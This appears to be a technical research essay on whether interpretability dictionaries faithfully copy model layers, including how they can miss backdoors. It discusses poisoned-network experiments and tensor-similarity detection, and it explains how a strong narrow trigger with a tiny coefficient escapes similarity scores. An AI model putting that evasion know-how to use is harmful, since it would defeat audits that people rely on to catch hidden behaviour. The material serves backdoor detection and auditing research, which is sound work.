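A quadratic in $d$ inputs has $(d+1)(d+2)/2$ coefficients for each output. The bilinear layer in the house-number network of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues has 128 inputs, and therefore 8,385 coefficients per output. A layer with 768 inputs, the width of GPT-2 small, would have 296,065. According to *Early Failure Prediction from Near-Anomaly Detection* (2026), $M$ is invertible only if there are more distinct data points than coefficients.

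Dictionaries train on billions of tokens, which is enough data, but the data also have to vary in the right ways. If one direction out of 768 is always 0, then 769 coefficients per output stay undetermined (the linear term in that direction, its square, and its product with each of the 767 others), and more text of the same kind doesn't help. A researcher could in principle look for such gaps by computing $M$ and checking for directions in which it is close to zero, but at this width $M$ has about 88 billion entries, and Lasserre and Pauwels recommend their method only for moderate dimensions.

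### Why ReLU networks have no such guarantee

A ReLU network can be zero throughout a solid region and nonzero elsewhere, whereas a polynomial that is zero throughout any such region, however small, is zero everywhere. For any finite set of training inputs and any direction $w$, there is a threshold $b$ larger than $w \cdot x$ for every input in the set. The unit $\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x - b)$ is then 0 on all the training data and grows without limit as $w \cdot x$ increases past $b$. Adding this unit to a network, with any strength and any output direction, doesn't change the training error. The backdoor in the previous section was a unit of this kind in the original, and the copy can also contain one that the original lacks.

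Other flexible families of functions behave the same way. *Engression* (2023) notes that two monotone functions (ones that only rise or only fall) can agree on all the training data and differ by any amount outside it.

This concerns what a network could do, but training makes some of the possibilities more likely than others. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary ReLU networks trained by gradient descent become almost perfectly linear along any straight line from the origin as soon as it leaves the range of the training data. They also proved this for an idealised two-layer network of infinite width. Such a network therefore gets most curved functions wrong outside its training data. It can learn a linear function correctly everywhere, but only if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When one input variable stayed constant during training, the networks extrapolated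 badly even on linear functions.

So a ReLU copy's behavior on unfamiliar inputs may be fairly predictable, but we can't tell from its training error whether that behavior is correct. These networks also had no sparsity penalty, so dictionaries with TopK or JumpReLU may extrapolate differently.

### Many copies with the same score

This problem is now usually called underspecification, after *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper compares this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations.

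The simplest example that D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ here is the number of days that a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 5$ grows by about 10% a day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.15$ and $D = 20$. In the standard model they use, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak of the first, and about 30% at the peak of the second. Both pairs of values fit the early counts about equally well, so the forecast depends on where the fitting procedure started.

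They found the same thing in real data. They built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each using a different selection of variants from groups of closely correlated ones. The models did about equally well on British participants, but how well a model did on them was only weakly related to how well it did on non-British participants (rank correlation 0.135).

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, where different models score equally well on the training distribution, from cases where the best score on that distribution requires a wrong model. Dictionaries can have either problem. If latents are plentiful, a dictionary that contains the backdoor and one that lacks it score equally well on clean data, so training does not favor the faithful one. If latents are scarce, the faithful dictionary scores worse.

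D'Amour and colleagues test for underspecification by retraining a model several times, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed, and comparing the results on inputs designed to stress it. Doing the same with small dictionaries would take little compute. If the retrained dictionaries disagreed on an unusual input, that would show that the training data had not determined the answer there. Agreement would prove less, since every dictionary might leave out the same backdoor, and D'Amour and colleagues call the method a conservative indicator.

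### Certificates based on sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses an SAE to give a formal bound on a language model's average prediction loss on new text, rather than on the SAE's own error. The method replaces one layer's activation with its SAE reconstruction, using only a limited pool of latents, and measures the loss of this simplified model on 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens. The bound is that loss plus the average gap in loss between the model with and without the SAE, a penalty for inputs that need latents outside the pool, and allowances for sampling error.

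The bound was 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, against 15.62 for random guessing, and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, against 17.97. The simplified models' measured losses were about half the bounds (7.37 and 6.43 bits), so the guarantees are loose. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that a standard bound applied directly to the model would be tighter, and say that theirs is meant to explain generalisation through sparsity.

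One part of the proof concerns the SAE's own faithfulness. The measured gap for Gemma-2B was 0.50 bits, and the paper's formula for sampling error adds about 0.1, so the true average gap on this kind of text is very probably below about 0.6 bits. But the proof assumes independent samples from a single distribution, and a large gap on inputs containing a rare trigger would hardly change the average.

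When they repeated the calculation on random tokens, the bound for Gemma-2B rose to about 27 bits, too high to guarantee anything there. Yet the gap in loss between the model with and without the SAE fell from 0.50 to 0.14 bits because, they explain, the model was reduced to guessing in both cases. A small gap on unfamiliar text is therefore weak evidence of a good reconstruction.

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) also uses an SAE to build a simplified predictor that stands in for a frozen language model. Sampling bounds of this type apply to a new distribution only if we have samples from it or a limit on how far it differs from the old one, such as a bound on the density ratio.

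### What should "all inputs" mean?

"All inputs" could mean every vector that the layer could be given, so that nobody has to guess which inputs will turn up. For a quadratic layer, it is also feasible to calculate the error over all these vectors, for instance by averaging over a Gaussian that covers all directions. A quadratic mechanism is nonzero almost everywhere in that space, so it can't be active only in a small region.

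The drawback is that most of these vectors may never occur. Many language models rescale each vector to a nearly fixed length before it enters the MLP, so all real inputs lie close to the surface of a sphere or ellipsoid. A certain quadratic polynomial is zero on that surface, which makes $M$ nearly singular no matter how varied the text is. Two layers that differ by that polynomial disagree on most vectors, but almost never on vectors the model can produce.

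Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues found a mild version of this. They trained small bilinear networks to find the second-largest of four numbers and compared a similarity score computed from the weights alone with the similarity of the networks' outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of nine input distributions but fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. They attribute the drop to these networks never having to pick the last number, which left many of their weights with no effect on the result. Differences between such weights don't matter if the last number will always be −10, but an auditor who can't be sure of that needs the score to reflect them.

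A narrower choice is to include only the vectors that the model can produce from some sequence of tokens. This covers everything the unmodified model can do, even on gibberish. But nobody has a usable description of that set, and there are too many sequences to run them all. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{150}$ sequences of 32 tokens. The set is also too small for some uses of dictionaries, because activations in a replacement model, or ones that a researcher edits by hand, can fall outside it.

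For a backdoor audit, the natural choice for "all inputs" is every text that a user could send, counting as a user anyone whose words reach the model, such as the author of a web page it reads. This set includes the trigger because an attacker must be able to get it to the model. The set excludes control tokens that only the operator can insert, and it changes whenever the model gets a new tool or a longer context window.

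Even over this set, the auditor needs to find the largest error, or at least search for it, rather than take an average, because an attacker has no reason to choose inputs at random. If all 32-token sequences count equally, a particular three-token trigger appears in about two of every ten trillion, so even a large error on those sequences would barely change the average.

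## Can agreement on all inputs be measured without data?

If both networks compute polynomials, a researcher can calculate from their weights how closely their outputs agree, averaged over every possible input vector. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues built a score for this, called tensor similarity, and used it to detect the backdoor in their house-number network without any images. The method doesn't apply to ordinary dictionaries, because ReLUs and thresholds aren't polynomials. Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would be to train a polynomial dictionary on restricted data and score it on all inputs.

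### From weights to a table of coefficients

The two linear maps in a bilinear layer are matrices, $L$ and $R$, and a third matrix $C$ mixes their entry-by-entry products:

$$y = C\,\big((Lx) \odot (Rx)\big)$$

(The house-number network has no biases, so we can leave out the constant 1 in front of the input.) Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$y_k = \sum_{i,j} A_{kij}\,x_i x_j, \qquad A_{kij} = \sum_h C_{kh}\,L_{hi}\,R_{hj}$$

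The three-way table $A$ is the layer's tensor. It contains everything the layer does.

Take a layer with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output, with $L = (1, 0)$, $R = (1, 2)$ and $C = 1$. It computes

$$f(x) = x_1(x_1 + 2x_2) = x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2$$

Suppose $x_2$ is nonzero only when a trigger is present, so that $2x_1x_2$ is a backdoor. With a single output the tensor is just a matrix:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

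Swapping $L$ and $R$ leaves the function the same, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, but it moves the 2 to the bottom left corner of the matrix. The usual way to compare two such matrices is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the lengths of both matrices (the square roots of their sums of squares). It gives 1 for matrices that are equal up to a positive factor and 0 for matrices with no nonzero entries in the same positions. Here it gives 0.2, even though the two layers compute the same function.

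Raw weights have further ambiguities. Doubling a row of $L$ and halving the same row of $R$ has no effect on the function, and neither does listing the hidden units in a different order. Those changes already cancel out in the tensor. To cancel the swap as well, we replace $A_{12}$ and $A_{21}$ with their average, since only their sum affects the output. This is symmetrisation, and it turns both versions of the example into

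$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each quadratic function has exactly one symmetric table, so the cosine between two symmetrised tables is 1 if and only if the two layers compute the same function, up to a positive factor.

A copy still scores 1 if it multiplies the correct output by the same positive factor, such as one half, on every input. This matters for dictionaries because a sparsity penalty tends to shrink their outputs, so a researcher would have to check the scale separately.

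### Weighting the inputs

A bilinear transcoder trained only on clean data, where $x_2$ is always 0, might learn $g(x) = x_1^2$. Its error on clean data is zero. Its table has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so its cosine with the original is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58.

That number compares coefficients. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also derive a version that compares outputs. Draw every input entry independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, multiply the two layers' outputs together, and average. For two quadratic functions with symmetric tables $A$ and $B$ the answer is

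$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,g(x)] = 2\,\langle A, B\rangle + \text{tr}(A)\,\text{tr}(B)$$

where $\langle A, B\rangle$ adds up the products of matching entries and $\text{tr}$ adds up the diagonal. For $f$ and $g$ this is $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 3$. For $f$ with itself it is 7, and for $g$ with itself it is 3. The score is $3/\sqrt{7 \times 3}$, or about 0.65, and we never had to draw a sample.

If the score is $s$ and we rescale the copy to minimize its mean squared error, that error is $1 - s^2$ times the original's mean squared output. In the example this is 57%. Even a score of 0.99 leaves 2% of the squared output unexplained.

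The trace term can give a positive score to two functions that depend on entirely different inputs. For example, the cosine between the tables of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ is 0, but their Gaussian score is 1/3 because neither output is ever negative.

### Several layers at once

The full table grows rapidly as layers are stacked. Two bilinear layers of width 128 give a polynomial of degree 4 with roughly 270 million table entries per output, and a third layer raises this to about $7 \times 10^{16}$. A table of that size is too large to store in practice, but the inner product of two such tables can be computed without storing them.

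The method is a recursion that starts at the input and keeps one small matrix, $G$. After each layer, $G$ holds the inner product between every output of that layer in one network and every output of the same layer in the other. It begins as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it by

$$G' = C_A\Big[(L_A G L_B^\top) \odot (R_A G R_B^\top) + (L_A G R_B^\top) \odot (R_A G L_B^\top)\Big]C_B^\top$$

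The two products inside the brackets carry out the symmetrisation. One matches $L$ with $L$ and $R$ with $R$, and the other matches $L$ with $R$ and $R$ with $L$. After the last layer, the diagonal entries of $G$ sum to the inner product of the two full tables.

For $f$ and $g$, the brackets equal $1 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 2$. For $f$ with itself they equal $1 \times 5 + 1 \times 1 = 6$, and for $g$ with itself they equal 2. The cosine is therefore $2/\sqrt{12}$, which matches the earlier 0.58, not the 0.65. The recursion in the paper's appendix leaves out the trace term, so it compares coefficients and doesn't give the exact Gaussian average of the outputs. The missing term is easy to add for one layer.

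Depth causes a more serious problem, because two deep networks that agree on every input can still score 0. The recursion symmetrises each layer separately, since symmetrising the whole network would mean building the full table. For example, two networks with four inputs can both return $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ on every input. One computes $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ in its first layer and multiplies them in its second. The other computes $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$ and multiplies those. No first-layer product in one network matches any in the other, so every entry of $G$ is 0 after the first layer, and so is the final score.

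For deep networks, a score of 1 proves that the outputs agree everywhere (up to a positive factor), but a low score doesn't prove that they disagree, because the networks may compute the same outputs by different steps.

### The backdoor experiment

The house-number network doesn't have this problem because it has only one bilinear layer. A linear layer maps a greyscale photograph to 128 numbers, a bilinear layer with 256 hidden units transforms them, and another linear layer computes a score for each digit. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used about 73,000 training images and stamped the black diamond on 10% of them to plant the backdoor.

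The attack succeeded 96% of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 85% in training and 81% in testing, and according to the paper, standard performance measures like these do not reveal the attack.

The researchers then compared saved copies of the network (checkpoints) from before and after the poisoning, in pairs. For each measure, they took the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the poisoning and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides. This contrast should be near 0 for a measure that doesn't detect the backdoor.

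| What is compared | Contrast between before and after |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 only | 0.43 |

Images with the trigger give the largest contrast, but an auditor doesn't have them. Among the measures that don't need the trigger, tensor similarity gives the largest contrast, and restricting it to one digit's part of the tensor (a slice) nearly doubles that contrast. An auditor who doesn't know which digit was attacked could try all ten slices. The equivalent search would be harder in a language model, because there are tens of thousands of possible next tokens and a backdoor may change whole paragraphs.

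I would not read too much into the gap between 0.15 and 0.24 in either direction. The paper doesn't give the contrast for a network that kept training on clean images for the same time, so some of each figure could come from the extra training. But the experiment also favors raw weights, because all the checkpoints come from one training run and the hidden units mostly stay where they were. A transcoder doesn't share a training run with the layer it copies, so comparing their raw weights would be close to meaningless.

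The backdoor was also unusually easy to detect, because a quadratic layer can keep it completely inactive on clean images only if those images leave some combination of pixels unused. The weights that respond to the diamond probably also change the "9" output slightly on ordinary photographs, which may partly explain why the outputs on clean images changed at all. A backdoor that activates only above a sharp threshold would be a harder test, but this architecture can't contain one.

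### Comparing against what?

Computing each number in that table requires a checkpoint from before the poisoning, so an auditor who receives only the finished model cannot do it. Even with an earlier version, the score reflects every change to the function, and most changes to a model are benign. Other methods detect backdoors from the weights of ordinary language models, and some of them also require an earlier version.

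This objection is much weaker when judging whether a dictionary is faithful. The dictionary is a copy of the original layer, so the original is always available for comparison. If both are bilinear, subtracting one table from the other gives the copy's error as an exact function of the input. For $f$ and $g$, the difference is $2x_1x_2$, which is the backdoor.

### Networks that never saw a nine

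Another experiment on house numbers comes closest to a restricted-data test. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and then added one digit at a time, with 20 passes through the data at each stage. After adding the 9s, they continued training on all ten digits as a control, then removed the 9s, and then put them back.

In the slice for digit 9, the checkpoints from stages without 9s resembled one another, including those from after the 9s were removed. Their similarity scores with checkpoints from stages with 9s were near 0. The control stage resembled the stage before it, so extra training alone didn't produce the split. Comparing outputs showed the same pattern, but much weaker.

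They also checked the result across separate training runs. They trained a second network from a different random starting point, saved it before and after it learned the 9, and subtracted one tensor from the other. The first network's similarity to this difference fell when the 9s were removed and recovered when they were put back. So the score can detect the same learning in a network with unrelated raw weights, as it would need to for any use on dictionaries.

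Still, these classifiers were trained on labels rather than to imitate another network. The missing experiment, which would be easy to run, is to fit a bilinear transcoder to the poisoned network's layer using only clean images, then measure its error on other clean images and its tensor similarity with the layer. The result isn't obvious because it depends on whether clean images vary enough in every combination of the 128 directions. If they do, a transcoder with very low error would have to include the backdoor, for the reasons in the previous section. If they don't, the tensor similarity could be poor even though the error is low.

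The other experiments follow networks through training. A bilinear layer that learned addition modulo 113 first memorised its training examples, then abruptly began to get unseen ones right. The tensor similarity between checkpoints showed that the layer kept reorganising after its test accuracy reached 100%. In a two-layer language model with about 2.9 million parameters, tensor similarity separated several phases of training, while other measures distinguished only the earliest checkpoints. The paper doesn't establish what changed between those phases, and it acknowledges that its experiments are better at showing that changes can be detected than at identifying the components responsible.

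### Which dictionaries could be scored?

Measuring agreement on all inputs without data requires both the dictionary and the model it describes to be polynomials. None of the dictionaries in the earlier sections are polynomials, and neither are most of the models they describe.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) describes a dictionary in which each latent is a quadratic function of the activation vector, $z_i = x^\top W_i x$. A penalty during training encourages each latent to be strongly active on only a few inputs, but no threshold forces it to zero, so the dictionary remains a polynomial. Researchers can therefore use the coefficients to add latents or compare them on all inputs, without running any data. Dooms and colleagues trained versions with different constraints on the shape of the latents and found that the versions picked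 out the same subspace of the input but learned different latents.

But a global score would be hard to interpret for this dictionary, which reconstructs the table of all products $x_ix_j$ rather than $x$ itself. With 128 inputs, the table has 8,256 distinct products, and a dictionary with $k$ latents can preserve at most $k$ independent combinations of them. The cosine between its coefficients and those of a perfect reconstruction is therefore at most $\sqrt{k/8256}$, which is 0.35 for 1,000 latents. The dictionary is meant to drop combinations that don't occur in the data, so a low score mostly reflects its size. This limit doesn't apply to a bilinear transcoder, because it only has to copy one particular layer and can have as many hidden units as that layer.

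A cruder option for ordinary ReLU transcoders is to run random vectors through both the layer and the transcoder and compare the outputs. This would quickly reveal the backdoor in the layer from the second section, since its trigger condition, $x_2 > 0.5$, holds for 31% of draws from a standard Gaussian. But a backdoor that needs ten independent inputs to all exceed 1 would be active in only about one draw in 100 million. A transcoder trained only on text will also probably do badly on random vectors in general, which would make a single missing mechanism hard to spot.

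### Can an average hide a narrow trigger?

An exactly calculated similarity score can be high even when a copy fails completely on some inputs. Suppose a layer adds up the squares of its 128 inputs, and a copy omits the last one. The cosine similarity between their tables of coefficients is $\sqrt{127/128}$, or 0.996, and including the trace term raises it to 0.99994. But if only the last input is nonzero, the copy returns 0, however large the correct output is.

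For a single quadratic layer, we can compute the largest error as well as the average. Over all inputs of length $r$, the largest error in one output is $r^2$ times the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of that output's symmetric matrix of differences. The matching eigenvector, scaled to length $r$, is an input that produces this error. In the 128-input example, it identifies the missing direction. For $f$ and $g$, it gives an input with $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally strong, which is correct because the backdoor needs both. The worst input seems more useful to an auditor than the similarity score, although it may be a vector that no real photograph or text can produce. Deeper networks have polynomials of higher degree, and finding their worst input is much harder in general.

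Polynomial networks of higher degree can also have a narrow trigger. For example, a network could multiply ten signals together, so that the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$ is large only when all ten are present. Under the Gaussian, the product's typical size is only about 0.002, but rare large values bring its mean square to 1, the same as for $x_1$ alone. An exact average calculated from the weights includes these rare values, while a modest sample would mostly miss them.

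An attacker can get around this by using a strong trigger. If the trigger raises each signal to 3, the product is 59,049, so a coefficient of about 0.00017 is enough to produce an output of 10. The backdoor then adds about 0.00000003 to the mean squared output, which is too little for any score to reveal in an imperfect copy. Averaging over a wider Gaussian would give the backdoor more weight, but it would also favour inputs even further from anything the model receives.

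Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues see the broad average as the point of the method. They argue that similarity measured on familiar data mixes up what a network has generalised with what it has memorised, and that claims about mechanisms need to hold outside that data. I think this is a sound argument against relying on clean data alone, but it doesn't make the Gaussian a good model of an attacker.

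### Are polynomial networks good enough to matter?

A score that works only on bilinear models is of limited use if nobody builds them, but many language models would need only a small change to their layers to become bilinear. These layers have the form $C(\sigma(Lx) \odot Rx)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth gate, and Dooms and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing the gate had a negligible effect on accuracy. Attention needs a larger change, because its usual softmax step isn't a polynomial.

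*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) tested both changes by training four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text until they reached the same loss. Replacing the gated layers with bilinear ones made almost no difference. The fully polynomial variant needed about 4% more batches of data. Allowing for the caveats, Riggs estimates that polynomial attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than standard attention.

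This result has substantial caveats. The models with bilinear attention had 10% more parameters. Standard attention also ran much faster on Riggs's hardware because it had specialised code, and he adjusted for this by treating the steps as equally fast. In smaller models, about the size of GPT-2 small, the polynomial variants did much worse. Riggs suspects this is because the code he started from had been tuned for standard attention at exactly that size. He also kept a normalisation step that isn't a polynomial, so a small part of the model falls outside the theory. And 500 million parameters is far smaller than current commercial models, so the experiment can't settle whether the polynomial variants' disadvantage stays small in larger models.

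Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues reply that polynomial networks would be useful test beds even if they never became competitive. I find this partly convincing for studying dictionaries. In a bilinear network, a researcher can train a copy on restricted data and then calculate exactly what it missed, which nobody can do for an ordinary transformer. But in ordinary networks, the most important thing a copy can miss involves a threshold that clean data never crosses. A single bilinear layer has no thresholds, so a good result on one could make ordinary transcoders look safer than they are.

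## Can a dictionary give the right outputs by a different computation?

A dictionary can match every output of the original model and still compute those outputs differently, even when its training data covers every possible input. In one experiment, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs to a small logic network reproduced every output but skipped one of the network's two steps. A substituted mechanism like this may cause errors only on unusual inputs, or only when a researcher edits the model's activations, whereas an omitted mechanism causes an error as soon as an input activates it.

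### A latent for one repeated input

The simplest known example needs only one layer. It comes from *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team. Olah calls the results very preliminary.

The original layer returns the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two neurons per entry:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

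In the training data, each entry is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns the original neurons almost exactly.

Olah then made a fraction of the training inputs identical. The repeated input was $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, and the transcoder developed a latent that responds to it as a whole and adds

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(s\,p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. Suppose $s = 2$ and $b = 5$. At $p$ the dot product $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the latent's value is 1 and it writes $p$, which is the correct answer. It is inactive unless the first three entries add up to more than 2.5. The original layer has no such unit, because it handles the three entries separately.

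If the ordinary latents for those entries were also active at $p$, the output would be twice as large as it should be. Olah found that they had rotated so that they don't activate there. For instance, the latent for $x_1$ might compute $x_1 - (x_2 + x_3)/2$, which is 0 at $p$ and equals $x_1$ when the other two entries are 0. With latents like these, the transcoder is right at the memorised point $p$ but wrong close to it. For the input $(1, 1, 0, \dots)$, it gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0, \dots)$ instead of $(1, 1, 0, \dots)$.

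This requires training data that repeats the input and a training penalty on active latents. At $p$, the memorising latent replaces three latents. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per active latent and $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data, memorising lowers the average penalty by $2\lambda r$. This agrees with Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure determines whether such latents form. His penalty levels off as a latent's activation grows, so it roughly counts active latents. Memorising already happened with 5% of the data repeated, when it was only marginally worthwhile.

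Language models memorise some of their training text, and a faithful transcoder should have latents for it, so a memorising latent in a real transcoder isn't proof of a fault. But the toy shows that a transcoder can also memorise something the original didn't.

### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

Olah proposes training the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input as the original layer does. A layer's Jacobian $J$ describes these responses by listing the derivative of each output with respect to each input. For the absolute-value layer at $p$, the block for the first three entries has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising latent above gives a block filled with 2s, so every output depends on all three inputs. The outputs at $p$ are the same, but the squared differences between the entries of the two blocks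 sum to 27.

Jacobian matching adds this difference to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

(The subscript $F$ means that we add up the squares of all the entries.) Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would take a great deal of compute, but we can estimate the loss using random vectors $v$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of $\|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{TC}}v\|^2$ over many such vectors approaches the loss above, and each vector requires little more than one pass through each network.

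In the toy model, this removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the three entries stayed slightly rotated. Olah also describes how a transcoder can spuriously improve the Jacobian match by using a latent with large weights and a very negative bias. Such a latent is barely active, so it adds little to an ordinary sparsity penalty, but its large derivatives can help the Jacobians match.

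He doesn't think a perfect match is desirable in real models either. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, activating that concept changes how the layer responds in about ten directions. Nine of those changes are side effects that a good explanation should leave out.

Olah didn't test whether Jacobian matching helps with mechanisms that are inactive in the training data, but we can work it out for the earlier examples. Suppose again that $x_2$ is always 0 on clean data. The random vector $v$ has a component along $x_2$ even though the data never vary in that direction, so training does compare how the two networks would respond to a small change in $x_2$. Whether this is enough depends on the term that the copy lacks:

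| Missing term | Its value when $x_2 = 0$ | Its slope in $x_2$ when $x_2 = 0$ | Does Jacobian matching detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5x_2$ | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | $x_1$ | Yes, wherever $x_1$ isn't 0 |
| $x_2^2$ | 0 | 0 | No |
| $5\,\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | No |

Matching first derivatives would detect the backdoor $2x_1x_2$ from the quadratic example, which ordinary training on clean data misses completely. It could also detect $x_2^2$ if $x_2$ varied a little. At $x_2 = 0.01$, the squared error in the slope is 0.0004, which is 40,000 times the squared error in the output. Matching second derivatives would detect $x_2^2$ even at exactly 0.

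None of this helps with the ReLU gate. The gate is flat below its threshold, so every derivative there is 0 and the gate can't be detected from the clean data. Many language models use smooth gates such as SiLU, which never close completely, but at an input of −10 SiLU's slope is only about −0.0004. The ordinary mismatch between a transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's would hide a slope that small.

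### Two steps copied as one

An ordinary transcoder's computation can differ from the model's only to a limited extent, because the transcoder has to match the model after every layer. Olah compares this to sorting programs. If two of them have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same program. A cross-layer transcoder's computation can differ more, because its early latents can write directly to later layers.

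Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested what happens in a network whose computation they had written by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons:

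$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

Either $e$ or $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and either $g$ or $h$ is 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer has one neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false. In the original network, the final answer depends on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and cutting that connection breaks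 the network. Separate transcoders for each layer also reconstructed everything perfectly, and kept both steps.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. If a latent is already active in the first layer, having it write to later layers adds little to the penalty, whereas activating a new latent in a later layer adds that latent's full penalty. When the penalty accounts for decoder size, it grows with the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all of a latent's decoder vectors. Four decoder vectors of equal length therefore incur twice the penalty of one, rather than four times.

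Folding several layers into one latent, as Ameisen and colleagues did with the Copenhagen steps, is correct only if the layers repeat the same concept. If one layer computes something that the next layer transforms, folding removes a real step. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases.

### Signs of the same shortcut in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so Lange and colleagues could look only for indirect signs. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones. Separate transcoders trained on the same data, with their losses added together, had roughly the same number in every layer. This comparison is fairly well controlled, and the argument about the penalty predicts the imbalance.

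Researchers traced which latents contributed to Gemma 2 2B's top prediction. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers. With separate transcoders for each layer, the contribution grew steadily through the model. The dictionaries came from different research groups, so differences in training could explain part of the contrast.

They also examined how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", which it does with near certainty. In the separate transcoders, latents for lists of present-tense verbs contributed to this prediction, alongside latents for words about selling. The verb latents weren't specific to the licence, since they also activated on 11 of 20 newly written prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from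 "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart to the verb latents in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit looked like plain memorisation.

The two dictionaries therefore support different accounts of how the model recalls the licence. The suppression test favours the account that includes general grammar, because suppressing the grammar latents had the expected effect on the model itself. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer version could still be accurate for this prompt.

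They suggested penalizing a latent separately for each layer it writes to, but hadn't tried it. A reader who tried this while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3 reported that it made little difference to the distribution of active latents across layers.

### Does it matter if the outputs are right?

When the study appeared online, a commenter asked for inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder and the original network disagree, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. The commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers agreed that this would be a useful test but wanted to keep the stronger definition. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, but a description of how one works would be false of the other.

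Such an input is easy to find for a simple lookup table. Suppose the latent for the combination $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, $d = -1$ is $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, and the other three combinations have similar latents. These latents give the right final answer on all 16 inputs. Now set $a = 2$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = 1$. In the original, $e$ is 2 and the final neuron outputs 1. All four lookup latents are inactive, so the copy returns 0.

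The copy can also be wrong without any new input. If an input makes the expression true and we set the active one of $e$ and $f$ to 0 after the first layer, the original's final answer changes from 1 to 0. The copy's answer stays at 1 because its first layer has already written it. Researchers often make edits like this to find out what a part of a model does, and the copy predicts their effects wrongly.

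Much of the disagreement is about which tests count. If the tests include edits to intermediate activations, most differences in mechanism lead to wrong predictions somewhere, and the commenter's standard becomes nearly as strict as the researcher's. The mechanism also matters to someone auditing a model, who can't test every input. Knowing the actual steps gives them some reason to trust a prediction about an untested input.

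### Simplified models on brackets and code

Before transcoders existed, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether simpler kinds of copy predict a model's behaviour on new inputs (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023). They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open.

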